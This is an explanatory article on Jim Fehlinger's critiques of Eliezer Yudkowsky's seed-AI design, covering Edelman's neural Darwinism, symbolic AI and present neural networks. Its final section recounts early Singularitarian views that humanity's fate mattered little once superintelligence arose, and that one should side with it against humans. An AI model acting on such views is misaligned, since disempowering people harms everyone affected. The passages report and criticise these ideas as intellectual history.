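# Jim Fehlinger's critiques of Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI designs and of the Singularity Institute

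## Fehlinger, the Extropians list and Edelman's theory of the brain

Jim Fehlinger is a computer programmer who, from the late 1990s, wrote long posts about artificial intelligence for the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Many were about Eliezer Yudkowsky, another list member, who wanted to build a machine more intelligent than any human. Writing as an amateur, Fehlinger drew on his reading, especially the books of the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, to question whether Yudkowsky's plan could work. Later, as a commenter on the blog Amor Mundi, he criticized the certainty and deference he saw among Yudkowsky's supporters.

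The plan began with a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own source code. Each rewrite would make the program better at the next one, and Yudkowsky expected its abilities to grow well past human level. He set out the design in a web document, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (CaTAI), which went through several versions. A companion project, Friendly AI, dealt with how to give such a mind benevolent goals that it would keep as it changed itself. In 2000 Yudkowsky and his backers founded a non-profit to pursue this work, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" was the novelist Vernor Vinge's word for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow. People who hoped to bring it about called themselves Singularitarians.

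The Extropians were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They started their email list in 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute a year later. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec, the keynote speaker at the institute's first conference, said robots would inevitably supersede humans. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, an outsider, described the Extropians in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as a California group of "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted every kind of technology as fast as possible and wanted to be rid of governments.

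Fehlinger was at first a sympathiser. In his July 1999 post *Remembrance of things transhuman (long)*, he traced his interest to an Arthur C. Clarke book he read in 1963, and described how his estimate of the time left before a radical transformation of the human race kept shrinking. H. G. Wells and Olaf Stapledon had taught him to think in tens of thousands or millions of years. In the 1970s a friend told him it would take a thousand at most, and a novel by Vinge brought the figure down to a few hundred. Moravec then suggested that it might happen within his own lifetime. Finally, in 1997, he found Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". In the closing paragraphs of his account, posted separately as *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)*, he wrote that the essay had introduced him to "a seemingly rational, intelligent person" who argued that the Singularity was unavoidable,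 barring disaster, and only decades away. He had not decided whether he believed it, but the essay had "re-crystallized" his view of the world, and a newspaper story about molecular computing now made him think that the Singularity was on its way.

In February 2001, eight months after his posts on Edelman, Fehlinger still called Yudkowsky's essays "fabulous" in *Kurzweil has street cred, it seems*. He had not managed to get anyone to read them, however, and was now sending his friends an article by the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead. Since he still praised the essays then, his posts on Edelman did not begin as an argument against Yudkowsky.

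The six posts are all dated 19 June 2000. In *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (1 of 6)*, Fehlinger (2000) explained that he had started a book review and it had grown longer. The book was *A Universe of Consciousness*, by Edelman and his colleague Giulio Tononi. Fehlinger read it against three earlier books by Edelman, one of which, he admitted, had sat mostly unread on his shelves. He described himself as "a computer programmer not a neurobiologist". Three days later he told the list that Edelman was probably a must-read for anyone seriously interested in the prospects for AI. The series ends with a short comparison of Edelman and CaTAI that mixes agreement with doubt. Fehlinger expanded it into a full critique the following year.

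### How the theory works

Edelman won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work in immunology, and he carried an idea from that field into his theory of the brain. The body holds an enormous stock of varied antibodies before a germ arrives, and when one of them fits the germ, the body makes many more of it. Edelman proposed that the brain also works by selecting from a stock of existing variants. He called this the theory of neuronal group selection, or Neural Darwinism.

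Selection starts in the embryo. Neighbouring neurons connect to each other more readily than to distant cells, forming groups of 50 to 10,000 cells. Adhesion molecules on the cell surfaces and the electrical activity of the growing brain guide this process, but neither fixes the final wiring. Up to 70% of the cells in some regions die during development, and a cell's survival depends mostly on whether it has connected to a suitable target. Edelman called the groups that remain after this "developmental selection" the primary repertoire.

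A second process, "experiential selection", then continues for life. The connections stay largely in place while their strengths change. When several groups repeatedly fire together, the synapses linking them grow stronger, making them more likely to fire together again. One group can take part in many such patterns. Edelman acknowledged that the parallel with Darwinian evolution is weaker here, because the selected circuits only grow stronger and don't reproduce as organisms do.

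Because chance plays such a part, the brain ends up with many groups that differ in structure but do much the same job. Edelman called this degeneracy, as distinct from redundancy in engineering, which usually means identical spares. Slightly different groups respond to slightly different inputs, so together they can cover stimuli that neither the animal nor its ancestors have encountered. Edelman therefore thought degeneracy essential to the brain's operation.

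The cortex also contains many separate maps, for colour, movement, touch and so on, with no master map to combine them. Edelman's answer was reentry, which is continuous two-way signalling between maps along many parallel fibres. In part 2 of the series, Fehlinger described the simplest case, in which one map receives signals from vision and another from touch. When an animal looks at an object while handling it, certain groups in each map are active at once, and the fibres between them strengthen. Later, the sight alone can set off much of the joint pattern. The animal has acquired a category without being given a label for it. Edelman also included the maps that control movement, because he held that an animal learns what counts as an object largely by moving its eyes, head and limbs. On this view, remembering means making a similar but never identical categorisation again, rather than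 fetching an exact copy as a computer does.

In Edelman's theory, value systems steer this selection. These circuits evolved to keep the body alive. They lie mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus and send fine fibres to almost the whole brain. When something painful, pleasant or new happens, they release chemicals that bias current activity and affect which synapses change, but they do not determine which categories an animal will form.

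Edelman's team tested this in a simulation called Darwin III, which Fehlinger described in part 3 and Edelman (1993) reported in more detail in *Neural Darwinism*. Darwin III had one movable eye and a four-jointed arm with touch sensors at the end. Its designers wrote no program for looking or reaching. They supplied values such as "seeing is better than not seeing", which in practice was a rule that strengthened whichever synapses had been active just before the centre of the retina was strongly stimulated. After exposure to shapes moving at random, the eye tracked objects and the arm reached for them. Given eight trials with each of 55 objects, the system divided them into two classes, with the striped and bumpy objects in one and the rest in the other. No two runs behaved identically. When the team removed the value networks, the behaviour did not converge.

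Edelman distinguished two grades of consciousness. In primary consciousness, reentry connects the memory of past categories, and of how good or bad they proved, to what the senses are categorizing now, so the animal experiences a scene that already matters to it. Fehlinger described this as a loop of three questions (what is out there, how do I feel about it, what shall I do about it) that the brain answers together within a couple of hundred milliseconds. Edelman thought that most mammals and some birds probably have primary consciousness. Higher-order consciousness, which he attributed only to humans, adds language and other symbol systems, a self with a past and a future, and awareness of being conscious. Formal logic belongs to this later grade. Fehlinger ended his exposition with primary consciousness and remarked that most roboticists would be quite happy to build that much.

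### Why Edelman denied that the brain is a computer

Some of the reasons are anatomical. The human genome does not hold enough information to specify every synapse, so the fine wiring depends on chance and history, and even identical twins end up with different circuits. Edelman argued that individual brains vary far more than any current machine could tolerate and still work reliably. Engineers treat small differences between components as noise and design around them, but if Edelman is right, the brain uses those differences as the variation on which selection acts.

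Edelman's other main argument concerns meaning. The symbols in a computer stand for things because a programmer decided what they stand for. No one does this for a newborn animal, and although the world obeys the laws of physics, it does not come divided into labelled objects and events. Anyone who describes the brain as a processor of coded messages therefore has to explain who assigned the codes, and Edelman thought the usual answers tacitly assumed a homunculus, a little interpreter inside the head. He also cited experiments in which pigeons saw a few photographs of fish and then responded correctly to large numbers of new ones, though they had no language in which to express a rule.

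Fehlinger still did not rule out conscious machines. He thought one could use a computer to simulate an organ full of random variation, simulate a world separately, and let the two interact to see what happens. He found this more sensible than John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who does not understand Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. Fehlinger thought the Chinese Room begged the question. But he then had doubts about the simulation, because evolution has set an animal's values, whereas a person would set the simulated organ's, along with the body, the senses and the size of the repertoires. In part 5 he asked at what point a value becomes so specific that the designer has in effect programmed the category. He thought the only way to find out was to build such systems and watch them.

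Edelman had conceded part of this seven years earlier, when he wrote that choices in the design of Darwin III's networks and stimuli could have unintentionally biased the result. His remedy was NOMAD, a wheeled robot with a camera, which moved around a real room while a supercomputer simulated its nervous system. This removed the artificial environment but left Fehlinger's question unanswered, because people still chose the robot's values, which Edelman described to the journalist John Horgan as "Blue is bad, red is good".

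Fehlinger also wondered how much computation it would take to imitate biological variety on uniform hardware. In part 6, he borrowed two figures from Yudkowsky. One was an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on 100 trillion synapses firing 200 times a second (the product is nearer 2 × 10¹⁶). The other was 10²¹ operations per second for a hypothetical one-kilogram computer built by nanotechnology. Such a computer could use 10,000 operations for each of the brain's to simulate its fine structure and still keep pace with it. He called this overhead the "selectional penalty" and left its real size to experiment. His doubts in 2000 were about the method and the computation required, and he allowed that a machine might do it.

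### The thirty-bit puzzle

In part 4, Fehlinger (2000) had discussed the newest element of the theory, an attempt to measure how much information a conscious experience contains. People can keep only about seven digits in mind at once, and some had inferred that consciousness runs at between 1 and 16 bits per second. Edelman and Tononi rejected this inference, arguing that an experience is informative because of everything it rules out. A photodiode that responds to light rules out only darkness, whereas a person who sees light rules out billions of other possible experiences in as little as 100 to 150 milliseconds. Edelman and Tononi concluded that the informativeness of consciousness must be "better than any present-day engineer could dream of".

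Fehlinger explained this over two paragraphs, reread the passage, and opened part 5 by saying he was no longer sure he understood it. Picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. For a billion items that is about 30, since each bit halves the list and 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Fehlinger spoke of 30-odd bits per second. Even at the speed Edelman and Tononi gave, 30 bits every tenth of a second, the rate is only 300 bits per second, and an ordinary telephone modem in 2000 was more than a hundred times faster.

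The calculation assumes a code fixed in advance, as Fehlinger noted. Thirty bits are enough only if sender and receiver already share the same numbered list, and Edelman and Tononi denied that the brain has any such list or anyone to consult it. A television screen full of static passes through a vast number of patterns, but only to an outside viewer; they make no difference to the set. So they measured information from within. Divide the system into two parts, X and Y, and calculate their mutual information:

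MI(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is entropy, a logarithmic measure of how many states something can take, weighted by their probability. If the parts vary independently, the result is zero. Averaged over every way of cutting the system in two, it gives what Edelman and Tononi called neural complexity. Static scores close to zero, because neither half of the screen depends on the other. A brain in an epileptic seizure also scores low: its parts are in lockstep, but they have very few states to share. In their simulation of visual cortex, complexity was highest when the wiring resembled that of a normal adult.

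This answers the point about codes, but it does not produce a large number. Mutual information is also measured in bits, and a change of definition cannot by itself turn 30 bits into something beyond an engineer's dreams. A larger number of states might. Edelman and Tononi pictured a conscious state as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuronal group in the "dynamic core", the shifting cluster of strongly interacting groups that they thought underlies consciousness. They put the number of groups at between 10³ and 10⁷. If each group had only two levels of activity and varied freely, a single state would carry between a thousand and ten million bits. The true figure has to be lower, because the groups in an integrated core constrain one another and so cannot vary freely, but it could still be enormous. If so, the figure of 30 bits is too low because it was calculated from "billions"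 of states, which was a wild understatement.

Fehlinger reached a similar reading through a diagram by the engineer Karl Küpfmüller, which gave 11 million bits per second entering through the senses, 10 billion passing through the brain and 20 passing through consciousness. He decided that Edelman and Tononi seemed to be crediting consciousness with the kind of quantity that passes through the brain, or at least with the dynamic core's share of it. One side may then be measuring the activity that makes a difference inside the brain, and the other the small amount of information that a person can attend to and report. His complaint that Edelman and Tononi never say exactly which quantity is supposed to be so large seems fair.

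### What other scientists made of it

Patton and Parisi (1989), in *Brains, computation, and selection*, recalled the lavish brochures sent to members of the main scientific societies in 1987 for *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman's book on the theory. An admirer who heard Edelman explain the theory over dinner told Web of Stories that it was like reading *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and by then a neuroscientist, called the theory "Neural Edelmanism", and Edelman printed the joke at the head of a chapter in his next popular book. In a talk reported by The Scientist's *University Briefs*, Crick said that *Neural Darwinism* contained "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas", but warned his audience not to infer that the whole book was good.

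Fehlinger also reported criticisms of Edelman's theory. Crick saw little evidence that neuronal groups exist. He thought reentry explained little, because it is hard to find a pathway in the brain that is not reentrant, and he pointed out that the psychologist Peter Milner had proposed in 1974 that correlated firing binds features together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that Edelman's model was a neural network and his reentry was feedback, though Edelman preferred other terms, and that nobody would know what reentrant circuits could do until someone built a whole cognitive architecture out of them. Fehlinger himself saw a deus ex machina in the stage where the brain is supposed to form concepts by mapping its own maps.

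Edelman had data to support his claim about groups. When experimenters showed cats a moving bar, neighbouring cells in the visual cortex fired in step at about 40 cycles per second while the bar was present. Two bars produced two independent rhythms. Similar stimuli also brought cells in the two hemispheres into step, until the experimenters cut the fibres between them. Edelman distinguished reentry from feedback by saying that a feedback loop corrects an error through a single channel with a defined input and output, while reentry runs through many channels at once and has no preset function. This distinction is clear enough, but it doesn't answer Crick's objection that a feature found nearly everywhere in the brain cannot explain what is special about consciousness.

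The quarrel over Darwin's name went on longest. Crick could see no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and the developing brain. The evolutionary theorist Richard Michod, reviewing the same book, saw a close one. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, traced the disagreement to two meanings of "selection". The broad meaning comes from George Price, whose equation reads

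w̄ Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

In this equation, zᵢ is some trait of item i, wᵢ is its fitness and w̄ is the average fitness. The left side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by w̄. The covariance gives the part due to selection, and the last term gives the part due to changes in the items themselves, such as mutation. The equation does not require reproduction, and Price remarked that it covers choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Edelman's theory fits the equation if the trait is a neuronal group's pattern of connections and the fitness is the group's probability of becoming active.

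The narrow meaning, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, requires units that multiply, pass on their characteristics and vary in what they pass on. Fire, for example, multiplies but has no heredity. Neuronal groups do not multiply, so Fernando and colleagues concluded that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for what Edelman described. They also argued that copying between units can make a search more effective, because an improvement in one place spreads and becomes the starting point for others, and they gave examples in which such a search beats one by units that improve separately.

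Another of Crick's objections bears more directly on Fehlinger's use of the theory. Crick wrote that if selection just means that some synapses get stronger, the term would describe almost all theories of neural nets. Edelman's distinction between brains, which work by selection, and computers, which work by instruction, would then group ordinary artificial neural networks with brains.

The part of the theory dealing with developmental selection has held up well. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* counts it as experimentally validated, but adds that Edelman described only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution needs many. A successor theory, Darwinian neurodynamics, proposes a mechanism for the missing replication, in which circuits copy patterns of activity from one another with occasional errors and the better patterns spread. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating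 the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe a working model of this kind and say that the adoption of neural Darwinism itself "has been limited". *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* acknowledges that experiments have not established that such copying happens in living brains.

Edelman's theory has had limited adoption, but it has not been forgotten. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) ranks neuronal group selection among the best-known selectionist accounts of the brain. *Motor elements of the third month variously predict individual later motor elements* names it as one of three major theories of how infants learn to move, but notes that it does not yet explain particular sequences in detail. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* lists reentry among the principal types of consciousness theory.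 Tononi went on to develop integrated information theory, now one of the main theories of consciousness. *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* traces its beginnings to the neural complexity measure that had puzzled Fehlinger.

Of Edelman's ideas, degeneracy has spread the most widely. *Morphological details contribute to neuronal response variability within the same cell type* calls it a key principle of robust biological systems and, much as Edelman did, rejects as a fallacy the idea that the brain is made of identical neurons. But degeneracy also appears in software. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, artificial networks that learned the same task from different random starting points developed different internal mechanisms for it. The researchers trained the networks against an explicit target, a kind of learning that Edelman classed as instruction.

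## The argument against building a mind from symbols and source code

At the end of his 2000 series on Edelman, Fehlinger questioned one part of CaTAI, the "codic cortex", which was meant to sense program code as sight senses light. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, had called the analogy with the visual cortex exact. The AI would notice small features of a piece of code, then the larger features they make up. Fehlinger asked how anyone could choose values, in Edelman's sense, for such a cortex without meeting all the old difficulties of AI in concentrated form. Yudkowsky replied that the work would start small, with an AI able to perceive a single function, and that a codic cortex would no more write programs than the visual cortex designs skyscrapers. He admitted that his method was top-down, because he wanted to know what he was doing as he wrote each line. This left open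 which layers of the mind programmers would write and which the AI would learn.

Ten months later, Fehlinger made a more general argument. In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, Fehlinger (2001) asked whether anyone on the list still believed that an AI could operate "in a purely linguistic domain". He admitted that he had CaTAI in mind, which was by then at version 2.2.

### Why words would not be enough

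Fehlinger's argument starts from the idea that language is a shorthand, which works because speaker and listener have similar bodies and brains and have lived through many of the same things. He took this from *Going Inside*, in which the science writer John McCrone reports the views of the neurobiologist Walter Freeman. On this view, a word is only "a puff of air" and carries very little of the speaker's state of mind, but it sends the listener to a particular place in his or her own memories. The listener then rebuilds a state of mind close enough to the speaker's.

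Edelman and Tononi gave the example of a Chinese character, which sends the same signal to every retina but means something only to people who read Chinese. The difference must come from what each brain does with the signal. Edelman and Tononi described this using mutual information, which they had also used to define complexity. The character and the brain share little information, but seeing the character greatly changes how much information the parts of the brain share with one another. They called the size of that change "complexity matching", and on their account most of the meaning comes from the reader's past.

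Fehlinger's next premise was that the world and the brain are both "denser" than any set of sentences. He was arguing against cognitivism, and he quoted a definition of it from a review of Edelman by the AI researcher William Clancey. *The Biology of Consciousness* (1993) defines cognitivism as the view that reasoning consists only of manipulating semantic representations. Cognitivism assumes that science can describe reality unequivocally and that necessary and sufficient conditions can define every category. Edelman had replied that events are denser than any scientific description of them. Fehlinger compared consciousness to a muffin in which the raisins are the places that words can reach. There is far more muffin than raisin, and only the muffin holds the raisins in place.

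Fehlinger thought AI research had tried to work with the raisins alone. Douglas Lenat's programs Automated Mathematician and Eurisko, and Copycat, which solved analogy puzzles with strings of letters, all took in and produced symbols of some kind. Lenat's later project Cyc, which tried to give a computer common sense by entering facts about the world in formal logic, seemed to Fehlinger the last gasp of the approach. This premise covers only one tradition in AI. In part 5 of the earlier series, Fehlinger himself had described researchers who built networks of analog electronics in the 1950s and 1960s and lost the competition for students and money to the symbolic camp.

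Fehlinger concluded that an AI consisting of sentences would fail, because sentences leave out whatever gives them their meaning. For lack of a better term, he called his position "post-cognitivist". Post-cognitivists see language as a by-product of intelligence, whereas cognitivists think intelligence is made of it.

The argument conflates what goes in and out of a program with what the program is made of, which happened to be the same in Cyc. The Chinese character is good evidence that a reader needs a rich interior, but it is no evidence that a system receiving only text could never develop one.

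### The contradictions in CaTAI

Fehlinger could not tell whether CaTAI supported or opposed the symbolic approach, so he quoted passages for each side. For the symbolic side, he cited Yudkowsky's claim that people who solve a problem tend to express the solution as code, and that anyone who really understood the problem "wouldn't be using neural nets". He also quoted another of Yudkowsky's documents, *The Plan to Singularity*, which called Eurisko the best existing example of any AI.

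Other passages by Yudkowsky are consistent with Edelman's view. He mocked classical AI for representing a light bulb by a bare token named "light-bulb", as if the name itself supplied the knowledge. His "Law of Pragmatism" was that any form of cognition that mathematics can formalize is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". Fehlinger found both views in one passage, where Yudkowsky wanted "mindstuff that both human programmers and the AI can understand and manipulate" but warned that code people could read directly would tend to be as fragile as that of a classical AI.

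Fehlinger thought, and apologised in case it seemed impertinent, that Yudkowsky had realised the symbolic approach was in trouble but could not drop it because he looked to the Singularity to save the human race. The Singularity required an AI that improves itself, and self-improvement required source code for the codic cortex to work on. CaTAI even refers to a human researcher with access to his or her own "neural source code". Fehlinger asked what would follow if no such code existed. If Edelman was right, nobody wrote the brain's wiring, and it has no program text to edit.

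Fehlinger saw a similar attachment in the list's arguments about digital and analog computing. Ten days earlier, he had suggested that people grew testy on the subject because they assumed an analog brain would mean "the party's over" for AI. He thought they were mistaken, since one could build an AI from analog components or even living tissue. Such an AI might have little use for a codic cortex and would have to study electrical engineering instead of computer science.

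Some of the contradictions are weaker than they look, because a designer can write the lowest layer of a mind as code and expect everything above it to be learned, as Yudkowsky told Fehlinger in 2000. The demand for readable mindstuff is harder to defend, because material rich enough to avoid the failures of classical AI might also be too tangled for the AI, or anyone else, to read and edit.

### The exchange on the list

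Yudkowsky answered Fehlinger three hours later. He supposed he must be a "post-post-cognitivist", because he thought he had left the old debate about symbols behind. In his model, code implements sensory modalities such as vision, concepts are built from modalities, thoughts from structures of concepts, and intelligence from thoughts. In the phrase "green hotdog", for example, the concept "hotdog" fires first, "green" then modifies it, and the result is a picture in the visual cortex. He held that much of the power to represent things lies in that picture, and that classical AI had only the structure of the phrase, with empty tokens where the concepts should be. Asked whether CaTAI was symbolic or connectionist (based on neural networks), he answered with "a resounding 'No'" and called the choice a false dichotomy that had helped to cripple the field.

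The writer Damien Broderick sided with Fehlinger and proposed Hopfield networks, whose activity settles into one of several stable patterns. In the thread Fehlinger had begun, Yudkowsky objected that such a network lacks the structure needed to picture a triangular light bulb. Two days later, Anders Sandberg, who built network models of memory, replied that he thought several linked networks might manage it, although combining the features correctly would be hard. Sandberg's optimism about networks has held up better, since image generators, which are neural networks of a different design, now draw triangular light bulbs on request.

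On 14 April Fehlinger replied that the choice between symbolic and connectionist approaches was not the point, or at least not all of it. He found the layered model "too static". The long passage he quoted from McCrone explains what he meant. A piece of information in a computer stays unchanged in one compartment, but in the brain it has to develop. A neuron or map reaches a meaningful level of activity only after the whole brain has settled, and by then its activity reflects the rest of the brain's response as much as the original stimulus. A model in which each layer is built from the one below does not allow for this.

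Fehlinger again said that Yudkowsky's particular weakness was his "burning desire" for a fuel to power the Singularity, and advised him to guard against it because "the truth needs to come first". In the same message he conceded, as he had in 2000, that some "honkin' big" computer might one day do the job by simulating the processes McCrone described. He objected specifically to a design that started from symbols and readable code.

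Yudkowsky replied to Fehlinger the same day. He knew the debate was unsettled, and wrote that he had grown up with it and that annoyance at its sloppy arguments was part of what had brought him into AI. He objected to what he called the Physicist's Paradigm, the belief that one major trick must be the whole answer. He thought intelligence needed many major tricks, and he ranked the role of symbols among the ten most important things he knew about AI, but not the top five. He thought the warning about bias applied to both sides. Because he already believed that building an AI would save the human race, he did not need to attach moral weight to any theory of how to build one. He tried to stay detached even from the hypothesis that it was possible, and he credited his habit of keeping morality out of theories of cognition with "at least a third" of his lead over everyone else in the field.

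This does not quite answer Fehlinger's charge. He had said that a person who badly needs self-improvement to work will favour designs that permit it, not that Yudkowsky found a theory morally attractive. A statement of good intentions cannot settle that charge, but a motive cannot make a design wrong either, so the design itself has to be examined. In response to the word "static", Yudkowsky said that his model had four layers of behaviour above the code, each with its own properties. This does not explain how the layers affect one another over time, which is what Fehlinger had asked.

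Yudkowsky (2002) dealt with this better a year later in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which described imagination as a flow from high-level features down to low-level ones, with the mind resolving conflicts along the way. To picture a triangular light bulb, for instance, the mind has to turn a flat triangle into a solid shape and then round off the dangerous glass edges. He cited an estimate that a cat has about a million nerve fibres running from the thalamus to the visual cortex and ten million running back. This account is much closer to Edelman's two-way signalling than the model Fehlinger had criticised.

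In the same paper, Yudkowsky made Fehlinger's case against classical AI at least as forcefully as Fehlinger did. He called semantic nets, which represent knowledge as named tokens linked to each other, "poisonous to AI research". He imagined researchers who don't know how a computer adds and try to store every sum of two 32-bit numbers as a separate fact. They would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. He thought the lists of common-sense facts were endless for a similar reason, because researchers had left out the lower layers that would generate the facts.

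### Learning by being told

Hal Finney, another list member, challenged Fehlinger on the role of experience. He argued that evolved brain structure must matter more than an animal's own experience, because a colt runs with the herd within hours of birth. Finney thought Cyc might have failed because formal logic was the wrong mechanism, and that teaching a machine about the world could still be a sound idea. He pointed out that people with paralysed bodies still acquire full language, which he took as proof that one can learn enough about the world "by being told".

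Fehlinger answered that experience should include the history of the species, stored in its genes. To the last point he replied, "By being told? No." He said being embodied was "probably necessary for intelligence", a claim that later machines could test. Finney's example of paralysed people is weaker than he thought, since most of them can see and hear, and all of them have human brains.

Fehlinger also cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers of a language say and still contradict each other. If so, a machine could converse perfectly and its words might still not mean what ours do. That may be right, but then no conversation could count against his view, and Quine's argument applies to people as well.

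### The argument and present AI systems

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. People write the programs that define and train them, but nearly all of a network's knowledge is in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. No one builds a leading system by entering facts in logic, as Lenat did. Fehlinger was right about that approach, and Yudkowsky's suspicion of neural networks was a poor guide to what would succeed. The success of neural networks is weaker support for Edelman's view, because he classed training towards an explicit target as instruction.

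Yudkowsky's rule against single tricks has also fared badly. One broad method, training a very large network on a lot of data and then rewarding it for good results, has taken AI much further than his account would suggest. He could reply that the method contains several major inventions, and that a finished network may well contain many specialised mechanisms. Even so, CaTAI expected programmers to design those mechanisms one by one, and they did not have to.

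A language model represents a word as a list of thousands of numbers, which change with the surrounding words. This is closer to Fehlinger's muffin than to his raisins. The example of the Chinese character also holds for language models, because the same character produces different activity in a network trained on Chinese than in one not trained on it. Edelman and Tononi's point about the receiver's past therefore applies to digital machines as well as to brains.

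The evidence against Fehlinger mostly concerns what such a past can consist of. He was puzzled by a remark in CaTAI that a seed AI might absorb some human knowledge by surfing the internet. He copied it out and added, "**knowledge** from surfing the 'Net?" Today's models get much of their knowledge from text, a large part of it from the web. Yudkowsky shared more of Fehlinger's doubt than the quarrel suggests. In *Levels of Organization*, he argued that if someone gave every token in a semantic net a random new name, nobody could work out which one had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". He cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. A language model starts from much the same position, because it receives pieces of words as arbitrary numbers. With enough text, the patterns among those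 numbers turned out to be sufficient for many tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on text alone and released in 2020, could already translate, summarize and answer questions.

The leading systems of 2026 are a less clean test of Fehlinger's view than GPT-3, because developers also train them on images and let them attempt tasks and learn from the outcome. This training supplies some of the perception and action that he thought was missing. A defender of his view could add that people with bodies wrote the text, so a model trained on it draws on their experience. That is plausible, but anyone who argues this concedes Finney's point that a learner can pick up a great deal from what others say. It is still a research question whether a body would add something essential. The editorial *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026) treats embodied social cognition in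 humans, AI and robots as a current subject.

Fehlinger told the list to expect a turn away from digital computing, which has not happened. Part of his prediction holds if "analog" is defined differently. According to Edge's *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, the most interesting computing on the internet is already analog, in the sense that it works with continuous functions and not with strings of code. Neural networks fit that description, and Fehlinger himself called the digital nature of any real machine an idealization. But he also quoted McCrone making a stronger claim, that being digital matters because small rounding errors grow into large differences. Engineers now routinely round a trained network's weights to eight bits or fewer to save memory, and the network usually works almost as well.

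AI has come to write source code in a way that neither man described. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for training their successors. They learned programming largely from examples and practice, without a codic cortex of the kind Yudkowsky planned. Investors are also backing something close to a seed AI. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by the venture capital firm GV, sums up the investment thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code". It announces that GV co-led a $650 million funding round for a start-up whose system is meant to run experiments on itself and rewrite its own codebase.

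Fehlinger questioned the assumption in the first half of that slogan, and he was largely right to. A network's code is short compared with its weights, and nobody can yet read the weights as a programmer reads a program. Yudkowsky had complained that neural networks are hard to understand, debug or sensibly modify, and they still are. But Fehlinger also attributed to him the belief that an AI can improve itself only if its mind has readable source code, and that belief was mistaken. An AI can write a better training program, run it, measure the resulting network and try again, without understanding how its own network or the new one works. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* contrasts an AI that rewrites its own software with people, who have to improve by studying and learning. In practice, rewriting software and learning have merged, since much of the software that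 AI systems now rewrite is for learning.

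## Objections to the aims and certainty of Friendly AI

Fehlinger questioned Yudkowsky's aims as well as his design. He began in January 2001, three months before his long critique of CaTAI. At first he was mostly concerned with how Singularitarians sounded to everyone else.

### Detachment about extinction

The writer Charlie Stross had warned the Extropians list that people who insist new technology is always beneficial end up looking like idiots. Fehlinger added that some members could calmly contemplate events that would horrify most people. He cited Yudkowsky, who, as Fehlinger remembered it, had often said that humanity's ultimate fate was of no consequence once it had survived long enough to create a superintelligence. Fehlinger suspected that this attitude gave "the willies" to people like Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had published a well-known warning about new technologies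 the year before.

The previous summer, Fehlinger had heard Kurzweil speak at a trade show. Kurzweil showed graphs of exponential progress, including one of economic data in which the Great Depression was a small dip that later growth more than made up for. Fehlinger imagined a similar graph drawn after the extermination of the human race. If new minds filled the solar system with computing power within a few years, the loss of several billion human brains might barely show. It might matter as little to those minds as traffic deaths do to a society that wants cars, or a few dead cells to a person.

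This argument holds regardless of what Yudkowsky believed. A curve of total output or computing power leaves out who is alive to benefit, so a rising curve cannot show that things have gone well for people.

Another list member, Dale Johnstone, objected that by "humanity" Yudkowsky had surely meant "human-ness", not the people now living. Yudkowsky thanked him for putting it perfectly and said he had "changed positions quite a bit over the years". That evening Fehlinger explained that he had paraphrased from memory, but did not think he had done so carelessly. He had understood Yudkowsky's essays to mean that thinking people should help create a superintelligence, leave humanity's future to it, and take its side in any conflict because it would know best. He apologised if he had missed Yudkowsky's latest views, and said he had wanted to show what gives ordinary people the shivers, not to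 call Yudkowsky a monster. He had met that reaction in sixth grade, when he mentioned Clarke's chapter on "The Obsolescence of Man" and his teacher told the class that such ideas were hogwash.

Yudkowsky's own recollections support much of the paraphrase. He had argued on the list from the premise that nobody knew what the objective morality was. In *The Meaning of Right*, he recalled once wondering whether human life might have no value, because he distrusted any belief that looked self-serving. In December 2004 he admitted that he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He traced the error to his youth, when his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, and in arguing against them he had set himself up to make the opposite mistake about AI. These beliefs suggest trust in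 superintelligence more than indifference. If a superintelligence was bound to find out what was right and do it, then siding with humanity against it would be wrong.

By 2001 he no longer relied on that. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". But he later said that even then he had not really believed he could fail. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the real change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He had always known that he could die, but had thought of the Singularity as invulnerable. Now he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for going ahead. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code, although he thought this admission made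 a researcher lose a great deal of status.

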